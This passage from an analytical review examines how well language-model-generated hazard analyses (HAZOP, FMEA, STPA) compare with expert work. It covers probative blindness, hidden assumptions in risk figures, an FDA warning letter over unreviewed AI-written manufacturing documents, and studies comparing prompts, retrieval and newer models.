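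On space shuttle flight STS-50, foam insulation came off the external tank and caused the largest area of tile damage up to that time. NASA recorded the incident as Integration Hazard Report 37 and closed it as an "accepted risk". The report seems to have been a single line in a hazard log. The review before flight STS-113 relied on it, and the review before Columbia's last flight relied partly on the one for STS-113. On that last flight, in 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

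Language models could reduce copying because they can write a new list in seconds, but the new list may differ little from a copy if a team gives the same model a similar short prompt.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander studied these four cases (the batteries, the drilling rig, the shuttle and the insulation program) to describe what they call probative blindness. A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. They look for cases where somebody carried out a specific activity, people expected it to provide new information about safety, and the organization's beliefs about safety stayed the same afterward. Blindness is a property of the specific activity rather than the technique, so one HAZOP can be blind while another is not.

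An analysis that changes no one's beliefs isn't necessarily blind to hazards, though, because a thorough analysis of a safe tank wouldn't change them either. Unlike a blind analysis, the thorough one would probably have reached a different conclusion if the tank had been dangerous.

The shallow list for the water tank would not, since it reads the same wherever the thermometer is. Suppose the designers think there is a 20% chance that the design has an undiscovered route to scalding. A list that would look the same either way should leave that figure at 20%. Now suppose that a sound analysis has a 70% chance of exposing such a route and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

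(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) = 0.07, or 7%.

Rae and Alexander's description closely fits a team that reads the shallow list and becomes as confident as if it had done the sound analysis.

Some generated lists are informative, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular use of a list could have revealed a particular hazard than to call them all blind. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, experts ranked a failure proposed by a model as the greatest risk, so they did learn something from the exercise. Even the tank's list is informative about faulty thermometers, though it is useless for finding the closed outlet.

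Several conditions that Rae and Alexander associate with blindness apply readily to generated lists. An organization that mainly wants to comply with a standard now needs almost no effort to produce a document with the format and language of a hazard analysis. Blindness is also more likely when a team lacks the skills for the analysis or has no time to fix what it finds.

Another condition, a strong prior belief that the system is safe, may matter less for a model, which has no launch date or reputation to protect. But the person writing the prompt may have both, and can keep asking until the model produces a reassuring list. The Deepwater Horizon crew did something similar when they blamed unfavourable pressure test results on the test conditions and repeated the tests.

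Rae and Alexander present these causes as cautious hypotheses. They chose four disasters in which beliefs about safety played a large part, and did not compare them with projects that had no accident. They suggest asking how often safety work on accident-free projects leads to significant changes in design or operation. A company could easily count the changes that followed from its generated lists, but the count would include the second thermometer as a success.

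### Assumptions that turn into numbers

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to get a task wrong, and engineers use the results in risk calculations for the whole plant. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, argues that unconstrained language models introduce predictable faults into this work. A model may invent plant details, assume procedure steps it hasn't been given, or generalize from one type of reactor to another. It may also describe working conditions in generic terms, or discuss an error probability without keeping the reasoning behind it.

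The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can’t write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* gives a small example of ChatGPT inventing a setting. Given no context beyond an experiment involving a dangerous chemical, ChatGPT wrote a risk assessment for a secondary school and gave the location as "School Science Laboratory".

Assumptions like this are harder to spot once they have become numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leak occurs once in 1,000 years, and that a model puts the chance of operators responding wrongly at 1 in 1,000 because it assumes three people are in the control room. Multiplying the two gives one accident in a million years. If only one person is on duty at night and the real chance is 1 in 100, the result is one accident in 100,000 years. The first result looks as credible in a table as the second, and nothing about it shows that it depends on the staffing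 assumption.

People lose such caveats too. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers who estimated the damage were unsure of their findings, but the findings sounded more certain by the time they reached the mission's managers.

Hildebrandt proposes that the model work through the method in small steps, each with its own permitted sources. For example, general guidance could define a factor that affects performance but could not support a claim about staffing at a particular plant. If the plant's documents were missing, the model would have to stop and report the gap. He concedes that a completed form can still create false confidence when the evidence in every field is weak. He argues for the design and illustrates it with an example, but doesn't show how often the faults occur or how many the design would prevent.

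In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to examine what could go wrong when safety engineers use language models. They identified risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it, and proposed validation practices and training for engineers. They say these measures still need to be tested in real projects.

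Tetteh and colleagues' STPA of such tools includes problems that would matter most after an accident. The tool might keep no log of a call to the model, or might attribute two documents to different versions of the model without any notice. An investigator who found a gap in the hazard list might then be unable to trace its source.

### The record so far

A search for accidents, recalls, audit findings and regulators' warnings found none that anyone had traced to a hazard analysis written by a language model. The search did not cover recall databases, coroners' reports or the regulators for aviation, nuclear power, rail and offshore drilling, so such a case may exist.

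The nearest case comes from drug manufacturing. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan on 2 April 2026. The company had used AI to write specifications, procedures and production records. Its quality unit had not reviewed them adequately, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*.

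Purolea had also skipped process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process works reliably. According to the FDA's letter to the company, quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), Purolea's excuse was that its AI agent "never told you it was required".

Purolea failed to notice a real omission while relying on AI, but the documents weren't a hazard analysis, and the company was responsible for knowing the law. James Boiani, a lawyer quoted by BioSpace, sees the letter as a traditional action over missing oversight, except that software had replaced people.

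The FDA's remedy is to have an authorized person review and clear any output from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review that requires. Someone could check every procedure the agent wrote and still not notice that one was missing.

A survey by the company TRADESAFE suggests that harm may be more widespread. DeMarco reports in *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* that more than a third of the workers surveyed described errors in AI-generated workplace safety documents, and 20% said they had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to such errors. But these are workers' own impressions, and an "adverse outcome" could be anything from lost time to an injury. The survey also covered safety documents in general rather than hazard lists alone.

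Regulators have noticed that these tools are being used but have not linked their use to a specific case. Britain's Health and Safety Executive identified over 250 current and potential uses of AI that might affect health and safety, including generative risk-assessment tools. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the regulator's report includes over-reliance and loss of skills among the risks.

Poor records could also hide a case. MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says* describes a January 2026 review that found the US health service for veterans had no formal way to track risks from generative AI. The inspector general's later report, covered in TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools*, found that nobody could measure how widely staff used chatbots for clinical care. An engineering company that didn't record which analyses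 came from a model would have the same difficulty after an accident.

Researchers have demonstrated faults in generated lists, and investigators have found similar faults in human analyses that preceded disasters. Nobody has documented a case in which a generated list led to an injury. This may be because later testing catches most of the gaps, or because few companies have yet relied on such a list for an important decision. Accidents also happen for reasons other than a missing hazard. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that safety work could reasonably have been expected to identify but didn't.

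It may also be too early to see the effects. More than six years passed between the nail test and the 787 battery failures, and ChatGPT has been available only since late 2022.

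## Do experts, newer models or better inputs avoid these faults?

Experts also leave out hazards, write generic entries and disagree about severity. In tests of language models, expert guidance and more specific prompts have reduced some of these faults. But few of the tests counted missing hazards, and even fewer compared an older and a newer model on the same task.

### Lists written by experts

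A model's list should be compared with the list that people would otherwise have written. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), teams at two large English teaching hospitals each wrote an FMEA for the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared these lists with 22 past incidents involving the drugs, taken from three years of the hospitals' own reports. The teams had listed the kind of failure behind 13 of the incidents (59%). Of the other nine, seven involved missed doses and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route.

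Incident reports are an incomplete reference because staff don't report everything. The nine missed incidents were also of only two kinds, so two more rows would have covered them all. But a missed dose is not an obscure interaction, and staff had reported it more often than any other failure. An analyst using STPA has to ask what happens when nobody gives a command, which leads almost directly to a missed dose, whereas a team doing an FMEA has to think of it unprompted.

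The researchers also invited 56 other staff to comment on the result. Only three replied, and one named further gaps, such as the lack of a check for allergies.

The teams' grades were as open to question as their lists. They mostly scored severity between five and seven out of ten, while staff who reported similar incidents had recorded no harm or minor harm. This doesn't prove the teams wrong, because FMEA severity scores measure how bad the result could be, while an incident report describes what happened to one patient. But the teams also expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff mostly expected them about once a year, so at least one group was far off.

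Even perfect grades wouldn't guarantee a sound ranking. FMEA teams usually multiply the grades for severity, probability and detectability to get a "risk priority number". Grades of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do grades of 8, 3 and 8. If severity rises by one point in each case, the results are

4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and 9 × 3 × 8 = 216.

Shebl and colleagues point out that the grades are only ranks, so nothing justifies making one point worth 64 in one row and 24 in another. The same problem arises when a model fills in the form.

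Colleagues can also disagree widely before they settle on a score. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a UK radiotherapy centre where staff separately scored 34 possible failures in lung treatment. For half of the failures, the scores for severity, frequency or detectability varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The staff then met, agreed on final scores, removed two failures and added four. A reader who saw only the agreed scores would not know how uncertain they were.

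The centre's table also has some shallow entries. The two failures with the highest risk priority numbers are specific (one is overriding a failed dose check), but the potential cause given for both is "Human error". A separate column has more precise codes, such as poor judgement.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, including a university, a regulator and several research institutes, analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. The teams worked from the same documents, had one site visit and agreed on common assumptions.

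Some teams used probabilities to rank the possible accidents and others didn't, which could lead to completely different conclusions. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on the order, but estimates of how often a given accident would happen varied widely. Severity ratings from language models likewise can agree on the order of hazards without agreeing on their size.

Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise, long before chatbots, in which teams of engineers estimated the reliability of technical systems. The teams were overconfident: the margin of error each gave for its estimate was much narrower than the spread between the teams.

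Several studies of language models use a single expert analysis as the reference. If researchers had scored the ammonia exercise this way, against one of the seven teams' analyses, the other six teams would have lost marks for differences in approach as well as for mistakes. Scoring a second expert's list the same way as the model's would show how much of the model's shortfall is ordinary disagreement between analysts.

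Experts also run out of time. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* reports that groups with limited time for discussion mainly recorded common failures from routine practice. These groups were trainees, so an experienced team might do better. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics for an FMEA and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 were not completed because the participants had no time.

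For those seven topics, the realistic alternative to a generated list was no list. Cost would hardly have been an obstacle to generating one, since in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* Llama produced a HAZOP worksheet for about one US cent. A shallow list could still do harm if it persuaded a hospital that somebody had analysed the risks.

None of this shows whether models or experts leave out more. The hospital teams missed the failures behind 41% of the reported incidents, but Shebl and colleagues had no model-generated list to compare with the teams' work. Someone could ask a model for the same FMEA and check it against the same incidents. The result could be misleading, though, because the model may have been trained on the paper's abstract, which mentions the omitted doses.

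### ChatGPT alone and ChatGPT with experts

Qi and colleagues compared an early version of ChatGPT with published expert analyses of two systems. One was automatic emergency braking in cars. The other adjusted customers' electricity use to relieve pressure on the grid. The researchers tried three ways of working:

- *One request.* The experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the whole STPA.
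- *Step by step.* The experts sent an instruction for each step but didn't question the answers.
- *Joint analysis.* The experts studied each answer, added their own knowledge and then wrote the next question.

Given a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe commands that the expert analyses lacked but missed others that they included. The other two arrangements each produced everything in the expert lists and more, and the joint analysis did best. Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is inadequate without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration may outperform experts.

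The expert lists set a fairly low standard. For the braking command, the published analysis has four entries, one of which is "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard." That entry gives no situation in which the braking would be dangerous, so Leveson and Thomas would reject it. The same analysis lists inadequate sensor signals as a hazard, although they are a cause. In the electricity analysis, one entry has "TBD" where the time limit should be.

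The joint analysis also had the advantage of more expert work. A new group of experts reviewed a system that others had already analysed, and they might well have found something new without ChatGPT. A fairer test would give the same experts the same number of hours with and without it.

Even so, there is a good argument for combining models with experts. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model can list generally known risks that analysts overlook, while analysts know about risks that are new or specific to their system. The hospitals' missed doses would fall in the first group and the water tank's closed outlet in the second, at least for a model that doesn't work out the physics. If this is right, using a model should reduce some expert omissions, but experts would still have to look for interactions specific to the design.

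### More relevant entries, but fewer of them

Qi and colleagues also tested the wording of the prompt. They asked ChatGPT about 38 commands from three versions of the electricity system, using three prompts for each command, which produced 114 lists. One prompt was a plain question. In the general prompt, they told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, be more specific and avoid redundant answers. In the STPA prompt, they named the sender, the command and the recipient, and asked for all four types of unsafe command with the context and the related hazards.

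| Comparison | Correct entries per command | Share of entries that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt against plain question | 1.3 more (not significant) | 3 points higher (not significant) |
| STPA prompt against plain question | 0.2 fewer (not significant) | 9 points higher |
| STPA prompt against general prompt | 1.5 fewer | 6 points higher |

The STPA prompt reduced the share of wrong or irrelevant entries. Qi and colleagues add that it made the results less comprehensive, but the evidence for this is weaker. The STPA prompt produced clearly fewer correct entries only in comparison with the general prompt, not the plain question, and even then the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about three entries.

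Also, an entry counted as correct if it was accurate and useful, even if it repeated another one. The general prompt's extra 1.5 entries could be new unsafe commands or old ones in different words. The commands came from three versions of one system, so they are not 38 independent tests.

Qi and colleagues suspect that the narrower prompt made ChatGPT more conservative. The STPA tool built by Tetteh and colleagues showed a similar effect when they had it analyse its own design with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Over three runs, it produced an average of 143 unsafe commands with no principles in the prompt and 97 with the full set. The standard deviation between runs also fell from 18% of the average to about 2%.

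The researchers scanned the text for 21 themes that a sound analysis should touch on, and the average number found fell only from 13.7 to 12.3, even though the number of entries fell by a third. Perhaps many of the lost entries had added little. But the scan only looks for keywords, so it could easily miss the loss of one important hazard.

### What "accuracy" counted

Raeisdanaei and colleagues say that language models can complete STPA tasks "with a high degree of accuracy". They measured the accuracy of GPT-4o's lists by the share of entries that annotators marked correct and useful, which was 39 of 50 unsafe commands (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%).

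Omissions can't lower this score, because it counts only the scenarios the model wrote. A model that wrote only one scenario would score 100% if that scenario was good. If the braking system had 320 scenarios, the researchers' estimate for a small system, a list of 50 would cover at most 16% of them, even if every entry were correct.

The score doesn't exclude shallow entries either. The first five scenarios that the paper prints include these two:

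- "Aircraft autopilot malfunctions mid-flight, leading to loss of minimum separation standards."
- "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity."

The first would be true of any aircraft with an autopilot, and the second is almost a tautology. Neither contains any information about the wheel-braking system the engineers were supposed to be analysing. Since the annotators marked only one of the 50 scenarios as useless, they must have accepted at least one of these two as useful.

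The unsafe commands scored lower but are better entries. "Autobrake Controller provides Brake command during takeoff roll" includes a controller, a command and a situation, all of which a reviewer can check. A vague scenario has fewer details that can be wrong, so a team that chose its prompts by this measure of accuracy could end up with shallower lists.

The "real-world STPA models" in the paper's abstract are worked examples from the *STPA Handbook*. They describe realistic systems but are simpler than a working project.

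### Adding past incidents

Retrieval is a common way to improve a model's input. Software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for US Department of Energy sites. The system searches 65,107 safety documents from 1990 to 2024 and writes a report on the risks of a planned job.

GPT-4 compared 20 of these reports with the work plans and scored them from 1 to 5. The reports averaged 5.0 for accuracy, 4.0 for both clarity and usefulness, and 3.0 for both completeness and specificity. Das and colleagues say the reports captured the major hazards but missed some subtle or facility-specific ones. If the scores are right, the reports were mostly accurate but somewhat shallow.

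The researchers credit retrieval with preventing unsupported claims, but they didn't have GPT-4 score any reports written without it. Reports written from the work plan alone might also have scored 5.0.

A separate test by Das and colleagues gives another reason to be careful with the perfect score. They asked 100 questions about 15 incident documents and compared the answers with reference answers. The best version of the system scored 75.3% for correctness. Answering questions is a different task from writing a report, but the gap suggests that a judge without reference answers may give scores that are too high. GPT-4's completeness scores could also be too high, since it had to identify the missing hazards itself, much as a human reviewer would.

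Retrieved documents also leave a good deal out. In a test on five work plans, 92% of the top five documents were relevant, but these made up only 24% of the relevant documents that the researchers had identified. The search did well, since those figures imply about 19 relevant documents per plan, and five documents can include at most about a quarter of them. But a report based on only five would omit most of the relevant history. Records of past incidents also can't describe a hazard that arises for the first time from the way a job combines people and equipment.

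### Keeping engineers in the process

The Fraunhofer tool mentioned earlier improved on an ordinary language model, which is a weak baseline. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a summary published by the German association SafeTRANS, reports that the tool took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts working alone. The summary gives no figures.

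The last result has two possible explanations, and it isn't clear from the summary which is right. If the researchers compared the tool's raw suggestions with an expert list, they found only that the model had missed some hazards. If engineers had already reviewed the suggestions and added their own, the result is more worrying, because it would support Siddique's argument that people find fewer hazards when they start from a model's draft.

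*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, Fraunhofer IKS's own post about the tool, says that engineers can quickly scan the results, remove duplicates and flag irrelevant entries. So the tool still produces duplicate and irrelevant entries, though the fixed format makes them easier to find.

Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium also looked at completeness. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, combined several prompting techniques, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, to analyse a portable system for producing water. People who knew the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, compared material written by language models with that of experienced engineers and concluded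 that the models are promising as an aid to experts, not as a replacement. Neither abstract gives scores, so they add little evidence on how many hazards the models left out.

### Longer descriptions

More detail about the system should help when a hazard depends on a fact that the prompt left out. Tetteh and colleagues tested this by describing their own tool in 66, 227 and 490 words. All three descriptions covered the same components, and the longest added detail about how they worked. The researchers then scanned the analyses for eight problems that affect AI safety tools, such as unlogged calls to the model.

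| Length of description | Unsafe commands | Problems found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 66 words | 60 | 4 |
| 227 words | 48 | 3 |
| 490 words | 80 | 8 |

The longest description gave the best result, but the middle one did slightly worse than the shortest. Leaving a fact out of the description can lead the scan to miss a related problem. The shortest description mentioned the log of calls to the model, and the scan found the problem of missing logs in the analysis, but the description didn't mention the part of the tool that compares results from several models, and the scan found no problems with those comparisons.

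Longer descriptions also led to longer output, which gives a keyword scan more chances to find a match. The analyses contained 6.7, 6.2 and 10.0 of the problems per 100 unsafe commands, so the longest description still has an advantage after adjusting for output length, but a smaller one.

Qi and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied the complexity of the input, but this is weak evidence against adding detail. The simplest group had only five commands, the middle one 19 and the most complex 30. The results are compatible with the most complex diagrams giving anywhere from 2.1 fewer to 2.8 more correct entries per command than the simplest. ChatGPT had also drawn the braking system's diagrams, at three levels of detail, so the extra boxes may have come from its general knowledge of emergency braking. An engineer who adds a fact about a particular car gives the model information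 it couldn't otherwise have had.

### Newer models on the same task

The July 2026 study by Tetteh and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between models, because they all received the same instructions. Four of them analysed the tool's own design from the same description:

| Model | Themes found, out of 21 | Unsafe commands | Safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 48 | 25 |
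| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 128 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 248 | 241 |

If the totals count all four slots for each command, GPT-4o named 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4 named 62. GPT-4o's analysis therefore probably has far more gaps. But a model can also raise its total by splitting one command into several, and the researchers had no expert list for judging how many of the 62 were worth separating.

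Slots marked "not applicable" get no constraint, so the number of constraints shows how many slots each model marked that way. GPT-4o mini has 25 constraints for 48 slots, which suggests that it marked nearly half of them "not applicable". Claude Sonnet 4 marked very few. Only an expert review could show whether GPT-4o mini left out hazards that apply or Claude Sonnet 4 included hazards that don't.

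On three physical systems (emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), the researchers also ran Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4 again found the most themes (11.7 on average) and GPT-4o the fewest (5.3).

Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the study, analysed only the AI tools. On the researchers' own tool it found 17 of the 21 themes, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 16 in the same experiment. Claude Sonnet 4's score varied by about one theme between runs, so the difference could be chance. Both models also found all eight problems specific to AI safety tools. A better measure might show a difference between them, because a keyword scan scores a passing mention of a subject the same as a subtle interaction hazard involving it.

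The prompt contained principles covering all eight problems, so Tetteh and colleagues overstate the result when they say the stronger models recovered the problems from the tool's design. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned none of the eight when they analysed physical systems with the same principles, so the models weren't simply repeating the prompt. But they had much more help than an engineer who had to think of the problems unaided. Without any principles in the prompt, the same two models together found six of the eight in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs.

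The other studies don't clearly show steady progress. In the bath-toy comparison described earlier, GPT-4 mentioned one fewer failure than the older GPT-3.5, but that comparison covered only one product. SAFARI, the car benchmark, can't show whether newer models do better because Wu and colleagues didn't test older models on the same cases.

Diemert and Weber's early ChatGPT results are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's scores in the study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues. The share of material marked correct and useful was about 35% in the first study and at least 78% in the second. But the first figure is a share of the words in answers to yes/no questions, while the second is a share of whole entries, which GPT-4o wrote with a diagram and worked examples to guide it. The newer model, the better inputs and the easier marking probably each explain some of the difference. Giving GPT-4o and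 a current model Diemert and Weber's original 78 questions, and marking the answers word by word, would show how much of the improvement came from the models.
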